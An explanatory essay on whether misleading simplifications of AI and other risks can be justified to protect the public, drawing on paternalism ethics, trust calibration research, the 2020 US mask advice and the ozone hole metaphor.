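# Is it justified to oversimplify what AI can do in order to protect the public?

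## What it means to oversimplify AI, and how to tell whether it protects anyone

Oversimplifying artificial intelligence (AI) means leaving out or distorting something the audience needs in order to judge it well, when a more accurate description was available. Some scientists, officials and campaigners make AI sound weaker than they believe it is, so that people will not rely on it too much. Others make it sound more frightening, so that people will take its dangers seriously. Defenders say this protects the public, while critics call it deception and doubt that it protects anyone. The dispute is older than AI. Health officials and environmental scientists have long had to decide how much of what they know to tell the public, and researchers have studied what happened when they were not fully truthful.

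Much of the argument about AI concerns chatbots, programs that use a large language model to hold a conversation. A large language model is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

### One finding in four versions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 easy questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions came in families of four close variants, and the paper also estimated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each. For the top five, that estimate averaged about 86% of families. Mistakes in reading pictures made up 73% of the wrong answers.

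The exam is harder for AI than a random sample of easy questions would be, because it includes only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. People also made mistakes. Without tools, they correctly answered 90.8% of the 136 questions on which the families were based, even though the researchers had already removed every question that fewer than three in four people could solve.

Suppose a science adviser has to put all this into one sentence for a public leaflet. Here are four invented attempts.

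| Version | Sentence in the leaflet |
|---|---|
| Simplification | "The best chatbots get nearly all easy questions right, but double-check what they tell you about a picture." |
| Understatement | "Chatbots often get easy questions wrong." |
| Exaggeration | "Chatbots are blind: show one a picture and it makes something up." |
| Lie | "Tests show that even the best chatbots get half of all easy questions wrong." |

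The simplification drops the percentages, the repeated trials and the comparison with people, but it doesn't oversimplify, because it keeps what most readers could use. *Educational Falsehoods* (Lepoutre, 2025) describes simplifying as leaving out some features of a thing so that others stand out, and exaggerating as distorting a feature so that it looks more striking than it is. Almost any short statement about a complicated matter is inaccurate somewhere, so Lepoutre reserves the word "falsehood" for cases where the speaker knows that a statement is inaccurate and could easily have made a less inaccurate one. The adviser's printed understatement is a falsehood in this sense if she has read the results, because the simplification would have fitted on the same leaflet.

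Different people also need different information. Lepoutre borrows an example from medicine, in which a strict vegetarian needs to know that a pill contains gelatin but most other patients do not. Similarly, someone who uses a chatbot only to draft letters can do without the warning about pictures, but a blind person who relies on one to describe photographs needs that warning more than anything else in the leaflet.

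An understatement makes AI seem less capable than the evidence shows. The exaggeration in the table does this too, but by overstating one real weakness and leaving out everything else. A description that reduces AI to a single exaggerated trait is a caricature. That trait can be a threatening ability as well as a weakness, as in "Chatbots are master manipulators."

Lying is a different category because it depends on the speaker's mind as well as the words. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement you believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. An adviser who last tried a chatbot years ago and sincerely thinks that chatbots often fail is not lying by printing the understatement, but a colleague who knows better and prints the same words is. A true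 sentence can also mislead. "Several companies' AI models have failed to count the mugs in a picture" is accurate, but would leave most readers with a poor idea of what those models can do. Philosophers call this paltering. The traditional definition counts neither paltering nor silence as lying, although some philosophers would include both.

Any of these versions except the lie can be open or concealed. A simplification is open if its audience knows, or can easily tell, that it is simplified. The adviser might begin with "very roughly", for example, and teachers do something similar when they present Newton's mechanics and mention that Einstein's theory has replaced it. A simplification is concealed if the speaker knows that it is not the plain truth but presents it as if it were. The same simplification can be open to one audience and concealed from another, since an engineer may recognise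 "it makes something up" as shorthand where a newspaper reader takes it literally. Hardly anyone objects to open simplification, so the dispute is about the concealed kind, some of which Lepoutre defends as educational.

### For their own good, or for someone else's

An adviser who prints a leaflet understating what AI can do may mean well, since readers who expect errors will check for them. Philosophers use the word paternalism for interfering with people's choices or beliefs without their consent, for their own good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, Gerald Dworkin says an act is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and whoever acts does so only because they believe it will improve that person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good. He counts lying as a clear case of interference,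 along with withholding information that someone has a right to have. A reader who never objects, or never learns that the leaflet misled her, has still not consented.

The classic objection comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant", Mill wrote, though others may still reason with them and try to persuade them. Mill was writing about force and social pressure, so applying the rule to misleading leaflets takes a further step, but later examples in the book support it. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him, because he has no wish to fall into the river. If there is only a risk of harm, he should be "only warned of the danger" and left to decide. The law may also require a warning label on poison,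 since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that it is poisonous. The warnings Mill accepts in these examples are true.

Later writers use the bridge to separate soft from hard paternalism. A soft paternalist would hold the man back only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows. Soft paternalism is an awkward basis for misleading people about AI, because the reason for stepping in is that the person lacks a fact, and the obvious remedy is to supply it. A false claim that understates what chatbots can do may bring some readers who think far too highly of them nearer the truth, but the same claim also reaches people who already think too little of chatbots and moves them further from it.

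Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, records two liberal arguments against paternalism. The first is that permitting it tends to do more harm than good in the long run, and the second is that it violates a right of autonomy whatever the results. Evidence from real campaigns can help assess the first argument but cannot settle the second. Dworkin treats every lie as wrong in one respect but allows that weightier reasons may sometimes justify it.

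Some protective falsehoods are not paternalistic. Suppose a health official knows that a chatbot gives sound advice on minor ailments, but tells patients that its medical advice is useless so that they will see a doctor. She misleads them for their own good. A security official who knows that a chatbot can help people break into computer systems, but announces that it cannot so that nobody tries, is doing something different. Most of his listeners would never have tried, and he misleads them to protect other people. Dworkin's third condition therefore fails, and the simplest form of Mill's objection no longer applies, because Mill allowed compulsion only to prevent harm to others (though he added that such harm does not always justify interference). The health official has to show that her patients end up better off, while the security official has to show that the gain to others justifies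 the loss to his listeners. A small firm that believes him, for example, may not bother to guard against such attacks.

In practice, the motives for oversimplifying often mix. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Anyone who had exaggerated the system's faults to the crew would have been trying to protect both them and the passengers.

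### Calibrated trust

Lee and See use the word calibration for the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse, as on the Royal Majesty. Too little leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. A person with calibrated trust relies on a system where it is reliable and not elsewhere. Strictly, trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour that more recent research measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

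An invented example shows why this matters for public warnings. A person answers 70% of questions correctly, whether they are of kind A or kind B. An AI system answers 90% of kind A questions correctly and 50% of kind B questions. The person faces 100 questions of each kind and can follow one of three rules.

| Rule | Right on kind A | Right on kind B | Right out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every AI answer | 90 | 50 | 140 |
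| Reject every AI answer | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| Accept AI answers on kind A only | 90 | 70 | 160 |

Here a blanket "don't trust it" does no better than blind trust, because the person avoids the AI's poor answers on kind B but loses an equal advantage on kind A. Knowing the AI's overall accuracy would not help either, because it is 70%, the same as the person's. Knowing which kind each question is raises the score to 160, because the person can then trust the AI only on kind A. Lee and See call trust that varies in this way functional specificity.

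The two blanket rules tie because the questions are evenly mixed. If a share *p* of the questions is of kind A, then out of every 100 questions, accepting everything gives 50 + 40*p* right answers, rejecting everything gives 70, and accepting only on kind A gives 70 + 20*p*. The blanket warning therefore helps when four in five questions are of kind B (70 right answers against 58 for blind trust) and does harm when four in five are of kind A (70 against 82). The selective rule scores 74 in the first case and 86 in the second, and it beats both blanket rules for any mixture of the two kinds.

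Even someone following the selective rule would accept ten wrong answers on kind A. Raees and Papangelis set a stricter standard, under which people tell right advice from wrong for each answer. If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, someone who always recognised the right answer when either of them had it would score 97 on kind A and 85 on kind B, or 182 in all. That is an upper limit, and no public message is likely to bring people near it. A more modest aim is to tell people which kinds of question they can trust AI on, and in the results of Kelly and colleagues an obvious dividing line is between text and pictures.

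Experiments suggest that indiscriminate caution does lead people to reject good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to solve hard logic problems from a law-school admission test and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans a jar held. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's model GPT-4o, some of it wrong, and answered again. The researchers tried three ways of presenting the advice more cautiously, one of them a disclaimer. These reduced over-reliance, but generally by making people rely less on all advice, including good advice. The disclaimer did improve people's choices on the logic problems, though not on the jars. A warning can therefore be useful if it reminds people to check an answer rather than telling them to reject it, since some people evidently do check. Across the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed,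 interventions helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

All of this assumes that someone can say which answers are right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe a hiker who asks an AI tool which path to take. The tool correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no trees for shelter, and when a storm breaks, the hiker slips and injures her head. It is unclear whether her trust was well placed, because she cared about more than the length of the path. Calibration is therefore a better guide for questions with a known right answer than for cases where someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job.

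### Five questions to ask of a protective message

1. Did the speaker know that the message was misleading? Someone who passes on an honest mistake needs better evidence. Someone who conceals a simplification needs a justification. Private remarks and later admissions are often the only way to tell the two apart.

2. Did people judge the risk better? Better means closer to the evidence, which is not the same as more worried. A campaign that leaves people terrified of a small danger has made their judgment worse, even if they now behave as the campaigners hoped.

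3. Did people place their trust better? With AI, this means relying on it for the tasks it does well and not for the others. With a vaccine or a consumer product, it means relying on the thing for the protection it really gives. A fall in trust is no success in itself, as the 140 right answers from rejecting everything show.

4. Did later advice and policy gain or lose support? A falsehood may work once and cost the speaker a hearing the next time. The philosopher Samuel Director, in *Public Health Officials Should Almost Always Tell the Truth*, considers such long-term harms easy to foresee, and thinks that officials must count them before deciding that a lie does more good than harm.

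5. Would an honest message have done as well? Director would let a government lie only where lying is substantially more effective than honest means. Lepoutre, who is far friendlier to useful falsehoods, agrees that speakers should give them up where honesty brings the same benefit at no greater cost. Necessity is also among the five conditions that Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, place on public health measures that override other moral claims. The others are effectiveness, proportionality, least infringement and public justification, and an official can hardly justify a simplification in public while still concealing it. This is usually the hardest of the five questions to answer, because it calls for a comparison. An experimenter can show one group the misleading message and another the honest one. In a real emergency the public normally hears only one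 of them, and any estimate of what the other would have done has to come from similar cases.

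## Masks in early 2020: misleading the public to save supplies

When COVID-19 reached the United States in early 2020, health officials told healthy people not to wear masks. By April they were asking people to wear them in public. In June Anthony Fauci, director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, attributed the earlier advice to a shortage of masks for health workers. It is not certain that anyone lied, but critics took his explanation as a confession, and philosophers now use the episode as a stock example of a "noble lie", a falsehood told for the public good.

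### What the officials said

On 27 February, a member of the U.S. House of Representatives asked Robert Redfield, director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whether healthy people should wear a mask. Redfield said no. He added that doctors and nurses needed N95 masks, which fit tightly and filter out fine particles, and said, "There's no role for these masks in the community." Two days later, Surgeon General Jerome Adams told people on Twitter to stop buying masks. Mediaite's *Dr. Fauci Admits Feds Initially Misled About Face Masks* quotes the tweet. Adams wrote that masks were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching coronavirus", but that if health workers could not get them, "it puts them and our communities at risk".

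In an interview with 60 Minutes, Fauci said there was "no reason to be walking around with a mask". The rest of his remarks, in CBS News' *March 2020* (2020), were milder. He said that masks may block some droplets but offer less protection than people think, and that wearers tend to touch their faces. He also warned that if healthy people bought masks, it could leave too few for those who really needed them.

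On 3 April President Trump announced that the CDC now recommended cloth masks in public, and said that he would not wear one himself. The CDC attributed the change to studies showing that people without symptoms could pass on the virus, according to PolitiFact's *Video shows outdated face mask guidance*. By September Redfield was calling face coverings "the most important public health tool" against the disease. He told senators that a mask might protect him more reliably than a vaccine (The Washington Times, 2020).

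In June, Fauci explained to the financial news site TheStreet that officials had been worried because N95 and surgical masks "were in very short supply". At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on 23 June, Congressman David McKinley asked whether he regretted not pressing people harder to wear masks. Fauci said he did not, because health workers had lacked equipment and "We did not want to divert masks" away from them. A week later, however, in an NPR interview reprinted in Michigan Public's *Fauci* (2020), he called the early mixed message well meant but "detrimental in getting the message across".

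### What they believed

The shortage explains why officials wanted people to stop buying masks, but not what they thought masks could do. Fauci does not say in any of these remarks that he had believed masks would help the public and had told people otherwise. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, states flatly in *Public Health Tells Noble Lies* that Fauci did not think his advice was true, but Sandman (2022) offers no evidence for this beyond Fauci's later acknowledgement. Lepoutre also takes it that Fauci deliberately played masks down. Yet the Newsweek article that Lepoutre cites is about a private email from February 2020 in which Fauci called masks "not really effective in keeping out virus". If Fauci had secretly believed in masks, he would have had little reason to write that in a private email.

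The advice against masks may instead have reflected real uncertainty. Ho and Huang (2021), in *Unmasking the Ethics of Public Health Messaging in a Pandemic*, point out that officials in most Western countries discouraged masks for people without symptoms during the first three months of the pandemic, citing a lack of evidence as well as the shortage. Good evidence was hard to get because a trial that exposed an unmasked group to the virus would have been unethical, and comparisons between countries could not separate the effect of masks from that of ventilation, crowding or quarantine.

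This reading can also explain the change in April. If only people with symptoms spread a virus, a mask on a healthy person can protect only the wearer. Once it is clear that people can be infectious without knowing it, anyone's mask might protect others. An official could therefore have honestly given both pieces of advice a few weeks apart.

This uncertainty does not excuse everything the officials said. Ho and Huang note that the advice against masks lasted a few months despite "disquieting" data from abroad about spread by people without symptoms. Health officials in Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea, drawing on their experience of SARS and MERS, had soon encouraged masks or seen people adopt them. Western officials also worried that masks would make people careless about washing their hands or keeping their distance, but there was no clear evidence for that either. Above all, given the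 uncertainty, officials could have said "We don't know how much masks help." Adams wrote that they were not effective. The two halves of his tweet can be reconciled, since a nurse spends hours close to infected patients and knows how to fit an N95, but readers had to work that out for themselves.

Officials may also have believed what they said partly because it was convenient. Because they badly wanted masks to go to hospitals, they may have demanded stronger proof that masks worked than they would have if masks had been plentiful. A shortage is a good reason to ask people not to buy masks, but it is not evidence about whether masks work.

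The advice seems to have been an oversimplification, but the charge that officials lied seems unproven. They never hid the shortage, which Redfield, Adams and Fauci all mentioned from the start. If they concealed anything, it was how unsure they were or how much they thought a mask might help.

The advice was also only partly paternalistic. The warnings about touching one's face and about false security were meant for the listener's own good, but the aim was largely to protect health workers. That puts the officials in much the same position as the security official in the earlier example, who misleads people for the sake of others. They would have to show that the benefit to nurses and patients justified the risk to, say, a supermarket cashier who believed the tweet and served customers all day without a mask. The cashier might have benefited a little too, since she might soon have become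 a patient herself.

### Director's four conditions

Even if nobody lied, it is worth asking whether a lie would have been justified. Director finds the evidence of one compelling, but invites readers who disagree to treat the case as an "if". He starts from friendship. Most people think you may tell a friend that you liked a bad meal, provided the truth would really hurt, the lie does more good than harm, you are confident that it will work, and you can't simply change the subject. Governments, Director argues, must meet a higher standard. They have far more power than the people they address, they know less about each person's interests, and people trust them less than they trust their friends. An official may therefore lie to the public only with good reason to be very sure that:

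1. people face a grave danger;
2. the net benefit of the lie is large enough;
3. the lie would avert the harm;
4. the lie would be substantially more effective than any morally permissible alternative.

These four conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a lie might meet them all and still be wrong. Director would extend them to misleading statements if misleading people is as bad as lying to them.

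Health officials can usually meet the first condition, and in early 2020 they did. The second and third are harder to meet. Before lying about masks, officials would have needed good reason to believe that the truth would empty shops of masks, that hospitals would run short as a result, and that the lie's long-term harm would be smaller than its benefit. Judging this takes economists and other specialists as well as doctors. *Lying to the Public for Their Own Good* (Capitalism Magazine, 2021) quotes Kerrington Powell and Vinay Prasad making a similar point, that experts on infectious diseases are not necessarily experts on social behaviour.

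The worry about carelessness shows how such predictions can go wrong. Director cites a review by Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau of similar earlier fears, such as that cyclists in helmets would ride more dangerously or that HPV vaccination would lead to more unprotected sex. The latest systematic reviews did not support those fears.

It is also unclear how many masks the advice saved. Redfield was already complaining in February about people buying them. By 8 March, CBS News reported, prices were surging and the largest American maker of surgical masks was struggling to meet demand. People might have bought even more without the advice, but an official relying on the third condition would need some idea of how many more.

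The case for a mask lie looks weakest on the fourth condition. Director lists several honest alternatives. The government could have ordered the production of more masks, told people to make their own from cloth, or temporarily banned sales to anyone outside medicine. He accepts that a ban is coercive, but thinks a short one is better than a lie that does lasting harm. He also expects that openly promoting masks would have led private firms to solve the shortage very quickly. That seems optimistic, since the largest manufacturer could not keep up with the orders it had, but his other proposals do not depend on that prediction.

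The events of April support him. The government's emergency stockpile was exhausted by the beginning of that month, according to The Hill, so the shortage had not passed. Yet the CDC began recommending masks then, and asked people to wear cloth ones. Without waiting for new research, an official in February could have said something like: "Masks may help a little, and we're still finding out how much. Hospitals are running short of medical masks, so please leave those for them and cover your face with cloth if you want to." We can't know how many people would have bought medical masks anyway.

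Director also argues from precedent, drawing on the historian John Barry. In 1918 Philadelphia planned the Liberty Loan Parade to raise money for the war while influenza was spreading through its Navy Yard. The city's health director, Wilmer Krusen, let the parade go ahead against the advice of other public health officials because he feared that restrictions would cause panic and interfere with the war effort. None of the five daily newspapers reported the officials' anxiety. Hundreds of thousands of people attended, and many died from the influenza that the parade spread. National health leaders, meanwhile, were calling the disease ordinary influenza "by another name".

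Krusen was playing down a danger partly for the sake of a war, while Fauci was trying to keep nurses safe. But Director argues that a rule allowing officials to lie whenever they expect a better outcome would permit what both men did. He thinks we should endorse only rules that we would be comfortable seeing our ideological enemies use.

Director is inclined to require less confidence when the potential harm is catastrophic. If one lie has a 10% chance of averting a mild harm and another has a 10% chance of averting human extinction, only the second seems permissible. This concession relaxes the third condition but not the fourth, so an official who could do about as well by telling the truth is not justified in lying, however terrible the danger. It also gives people reason to be suspicious of officials who describe every danger as a catastrophe.

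### Critics who allow no exceptions

Prasad, a doctor and frequent critic of American health agencies, would not let officials use the test at all. He wrote in 2020 that scientists and health experts must "always and only and indefatigably tell you the scientific truth". The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, writing about Fauci, says that scientists should refrain from noble lies and adds "all lies, really". Lepoutre, who quotes both, shares their qualms about misleading the public on masks but rejects such a general rule, for reasons the ozone hole illustrates.

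One practical advantage of a strict rule over Director's test is that officials don't have to judge their own case. Someone who has already decided that a lie is necessary will probably find that it meets all four conditions. The disadvantage is that the rule forbids lying even in the extreme emergencies where Director's test could permit it.

Powell and Prasad define a noble lie so broadly that it includes information the speaker considers only "possibly" false, so Adams's tweet could qualify even if he was sincerely unsure about masks. In City Journal's *Public Health's Truth Problem*, Prasad wants agencies to admit what they don't know and run studies to find out. That approach would have worked well for masks. But officials still have to say something while the studies are under way, and the public may take an admission of doubt as a sign of incompetence, a risk that Ho and Huang also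 mention.

Sandman thinks such dishonesty is routine among health professionals, and that the mask advice was unusual only because the message could not last, Fauci later acknowledged it, and trust fell as a result. In his account, they decide what they want people to do and then choose the facts that will get them to do it. They usually avoid outright falsehoods and, because they mean well, do not think of themselves as dishonest.

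One of Sandman's examples comes from his volunteer work for a state chapter of the American Cancer Society, which wanted companies to run programmes to help employees stop smoking. The chapter commissioned a study to show how much smokers cost their employers. The study found that smokers saved their employers money because they died sooner after retiring. The chapter suppressed the result and kept telling companies that the programmes would save them money. When Sandman objected, colleagues told him that health was a higher value than truth. His evidence comes mostly from four decades of his own work, so it can show that such things happen but not how often.

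### Trust after the reversal

Many Americans lost confidence in medical experts during the pandemic, but later than we would expect if the mask advice were the cause. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in medical scientists to act in the public's best interests rose from 35% in January 2019 to 43% in late April 2020, about three weeks after the CDC reversed its advice. It was still 40% that November, months after Fauci had spoken about the shortage, and then fell to 29% by December 2021. The question was about medical scientists in general, so the results might not show a loss of trust in particular officials.

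In polls by the health research organisation KFF, the share of Republicans who trusted Fauci for information about the virus fell from roughly three-quarters in April 2020 to about half in September, while Democrats' trust in him rose slightly. Both groups had received the same mask advice and seen it reversed, so that alone cannot explain the difference.

Politics surely accounts for some of the loss of confidence. Trump declined to wear a mask on the day he announced the new recommendation, and Ho and Huang describe political leaders contradicting or flouting the experts' advice until some people saw masks as a political symbol. People also argued about closures, schools and vaccines. But Fauci thought the early message had done damage, and Harvard Kennedy School's teaching case *A "Noble Lie?"* (2025) lists the changing guidance on masks, along with other pandemic policies, as a contributor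 to the loss of confidence. Critics may have kept quoting the advice long after most people had forgotten the details.

Surveys also can't separate three possible causes of distrust: the early advice was wrong, officials changed it, and Fauci later gave a reason that sounded like an admission. Even honest officials would have faced the first two whenever new evidence overturned their advice. Experiments that vary what people are told can separate such effects better, and some have done this with COVID-19 vaccines.

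### A break-even sum

Director says that officials must count the long-run cost of a lie, and a simple sum shows what they would have to estimate:

net benefit = harm avoided now − (chance of exposure × share of later advice ignored × value of that advice)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a lie about masks prevents 100 serious illnesses among health workers. If the public finds out, people ignore 5% of the later health advice they would otherwise have followed. Following all of that advice would have prevented 5,000 serious illnesses, so ignoring 5% of it leads to 0.05 × 5,000 = 250 more. If the chance of exposure is 0.5, the lie causes an expected 125 serious illnesses, 25 more than it prevents.

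| Chance of exposure | Expected later cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | +75 |
| 0.2 | 50 | +50 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 125 | −25 |
| 0.8 | 200 | −100 |
| 1.0 | 250 | −150 |

With these figures, the lie's expected benefit equals its expected harm when the chance of exposure is 0.4. An official relying on them would lie only if they thought exposure was less likely than that.

Dishonesty has backfired in some vaccination campaigns but not in others. In *Public Health Messaging that Aims to Persuade the Audience*, Sandman (2021) describes health workers in developing countries who told parents for decades that the oral polio vaccine could not cause polio, though in rare cases it can. He warned the campaigners that they would be found out, but the deception never came to light in a seriously damaging way, and he concedes that it seems to have done more good than harm. In the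 Philippines, officials promoted the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia without telling parents that it might make a later infection worse in children who had never had dengue. The risk became public within months, and the outrage set back campaigns against other diseases, including measles. Sandman admits that his general case against dishonesty in public health is "empirically weak" and that he may believe it partly because he wants dishonesty to backfire.

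For masks, the chance of exposure was close to 1, because officials were likely to need the public to wear masks later and other governments were already recommending them. Outside experts could also see the problem. Before the advice changed, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci criticised the official claims in a New York Times article, which the Cato Institute's *Against the Noble Lie* discusses. Director's point about coordination also applies to masks. If ten agencies must all repeat a lie, and each has an independent 10% chance of contradicting it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. At that probability, the net benefit in the invented example is about −63.

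The result also depends on how much later advice people ignore after discovering the lie. If everyone found out but ignored only 2% of later advice, the lie would cause 100 illnesses, as many as it prevented. At 1%, it would prevent 50 more illnesses than it caused. Nobody knows the true share for the mask advice, and it cannot be determined from the surveys, because they measure confidence rather than what people did and cannot isolate one cause.

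The calculation also overstates the lie's benefit because it compares lying with doing nothing. Suppose an honest appeal to leave medical masks for hospitals would have prevented 70 of the 100 illnesses without reducing trust. The lie would then prevent only 30 more, and it would break even at a 12% chance of exposure instead of 40%.

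## The ozone hole: the best case for a misleading simplification

The mask advice steered people away from something that may have helped them. But Lepoutre argues that some falsehoods leave people understanding more than they did before. One of his main examples is the "hole" in the ozone layer, which was really a thinning. Anyone who took the word literally was wrong about the shape of the damage but right that something had badly weakened the Earth's protection against ultraviolet rays.

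### From a thinning to a hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Silva writes in *Discovery of the hole in the ozone layer* that they met misinformation and resistance from industry.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay, Antarctica, had plummeted. *A visual history of the ozone hole* (Grevsmühl, 2017) describes how carefully they designed their graphs. They compressed the time axis so that the fall looked steeper than in an early draft. They also plotted rising CFC levels next to the falling ozone, although little was yet known about how CFCs could cause such a loss over Antarctica. Scientists reacted quickly, but few news outlets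 noticed.

NASA's satellite pictures had much more effect on the public. Each one combined about 140,000 measurements from one day into a view of the whole Southern Hemisphere. NASA scientists drew contour lines through points with equal ozone and coloured each range of values differently, which made a gradual decline look like bands with sharp edges. In November 1985 the New York Times printed a simplified version with a black "hole" over Antarctica. Rowland had coined the word some months earlier, but this was its first public use, according to Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know?* (2017).

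When Richard Stolarski and his NASA colleagues submitted their own paper on the satellite data, a referee objected to "hole" in the title. The ozone had decreased but not disappeared, and Nature published the paper in August 1986 with "decrease" in the title instead.

The referee had a point. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and one unit is a layer of pure ozone 0.01 millimetres thick at standard temperature and pressure. NASA Earth Observatory explains that they count an area as part of the hole if it has less than 220 units, or 2.2 millimetres. On the worst day of 2008 the lowest reading was 100 units, so even the deepest part of the hole had nearly half as much ozone as its edge. The edge is also a convention, since a place with 219 units counts as inside the hole and one with 221 does not, though both have almost the same protection.

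In September 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs. If current policies continue, the ozone over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level by around 2066, according to Climate Fact Checks' *Scientists Dismiss Viral Claim That the Ozone Hole Is "Unchanged" Since 1989*.

It is harder to say how much the idea of a hole contributed to this success. Grevsmühl thinks NASA's images played an important part in putting the danger on public and political agendas. But Schmidt expects that if Farman's team had not reported the loss, other groups soon would have, with similar effects on the negotiations. This suggests that the finding mattered a good deal however anyone described it. In Germany, the greatest public shock may have come after the treaty. Schröder, in *How is the hole in the ozone layer?*, traces it to a *Der Spiegel* cover in late November 1987,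 although Grevsmühl dates a cover on the subject to August. Neither Lepoutre nor Grevsmühl cites surveys of what people believed before and after they heard of the hole, so its value as education is inferred from the publicity and politics that followed.

### How a falsehood can teach

Lepoutre begins by arguing that an inaccurate description can help people understand something by simplifying, exaggerating or making the unfamiliar familiar. The satellite picture did all three. Its colours grouped many different measurements together, which made the boundary of the damaged area look sharper than it was. The word "hole" presented a problem in atmospheric chemistry as a broken shield, which the sociologist Sheldon Ungar compared to the shields in Star Trek and Star Wars.

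Metaphors usually distort something. Calling the atmosphere a greenhouse helps people see that it traps heat, but hides how oceans move that heat around and makes warming seem to follow sooner than it does. Stories also distort. A writer who tells the history of climate research as a struggle between a few scientists and some obstructive companies will probably leave out most of the peer review, but readers will find the story easier to follow and remember.

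None of this yet justifies concealment, because an audience can enjoy a metaphor or a story while knowing what it is. Lepoutre decides not to rely on the analogy with school physics, although pupils understand the world better for learning Newton's mechanics or Bohr's outdated model of the atom. Teachers who don't say at once that a theory is out of date often intend to say so in a later year, and pupils come to expect that school science is not strictly true. These lessons are therefore mostly open simplifications, and cannot show that concealed ones would teach as well.

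Lepoutre argues instead that the three mechanisms work whether or not the audience knows about them. A sharp edge makes the damaged area easier to see even if the viewer doesn't know that NASA's choice of colours sharpened it. The viewer does pick up a false belief, which he counts as a drawback. But some truths explain more than others. The depletion of the ozone layer helps explain a greater risk of skin cancer and a decline in phytoplankton, while the fact that the layer is thin rather than pierced explains much less. A viewer who learns about the depletion is therefore better off on balance, even if they wrongly believe there is a literal hole.

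A gain in understanding does not justify a misleading simplification if an honest message could have produced the same gain. Lepoutre thinks honest messages are most likely to fail when a matter is complex and urgent, the public knows little about it, and influential people are spreading misunderstanding. He defends concealed falsehoods only under such conditions.

The ozone hole clearly meets all of them except the last. Industry did resist, but the press was helping to inform the public. The New York Times article that introduced the hole also reported that scientists were unsure of its cause. Some suspected CFCs, while others thought that air with little ozone was rising from below or that the solar cycle was responsible. NASA's research flights did not settle on CFCs as the cause until 1987. The paper's readers therefore got a dramatic picture with an honest account of the doubts, and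 the picture still caught on.

### Would an open metaphor have worked as well?

It is unclear whether anyone used the term "ozone hole" to deceive. Lepoutre notes that atmospheric scientists knew "hole" was a metaphor and often put it in quotation marks, but that the metaphor became less obvious as the word spread among the public. He therefore tests his argument on a hypothetical case in which scientists tell people that there is literally a hole and hide the fact that there isn't.

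His account of the mechanisms makes this imagined deception hard to defend. If a sharp edge and a familiar picture help even people who know about the distortion, the deception is unnecessary, and Lepoutre's own standard rules it out. A newspaper could have been honest in one sentence: "There isn't literally a hole, but the ozone over Antarctica gets so thin each spring that scientists call it one." NASA Earth Observatory is open about the metaphor today and still publishes maps of the hole.

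Lepoutre answers that people who know little about the atmosphere might not grasp the danger of a thinning unless they believed in a real hole. This is possible, since "thinning" sounds mild and readers who hear that some ozone is left may assume that it is enough. But the falsehood would then work by alarming people as well as by helping them picture the damage, and we would need evidence that explaining that the hole is a thinning spoils the effect. Researchers could test this by showing one group the satellite picture with the word "hole" and another group the same picture with the explanation, then asking both about ultraviolet rays, skin cancer and how much ozone remains. Without such evidence, the ozone hole supports using vivid metaphors much better than it supports concealing that they are metaphors.

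The metaphor may also have done harm that Lepoutre does not consider. *Regarding the Montreal Protocol communication after the Kigali Amendment* reports that many people, whatever their level of education, confuse ozone depletion with climate change. The word "hole" may have contributed, because it is easy to imagine a hole in the sky letting in heat, though years of news about two separate problems in the atmosphere might have confused people anyway. Thinking that the hole is the main cause of global warming is a more serious mistake than being wrong about its shape, because people who think so may try to stop warming by avoiding spray cans rather than by burning less fossil fuel.

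### Masking disagreement among climate scientists

Concealment matters more in another of Lepoutre's examples. He builds on *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), in which the philosopher Stephen John argues that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent.

John starts from two assumptions that non-experts make when they learn from experts. The first is that scientific institutions are working properly, so whatever scientists announce has met scientific standards. The second is that claims meeting those standards deserve belief. Climate sceptics typically accept the standards but doubt the institutions. According to John, many people judge those institutions by an idealised picture of science, so seeing how scientists really work can make them distrust good results.

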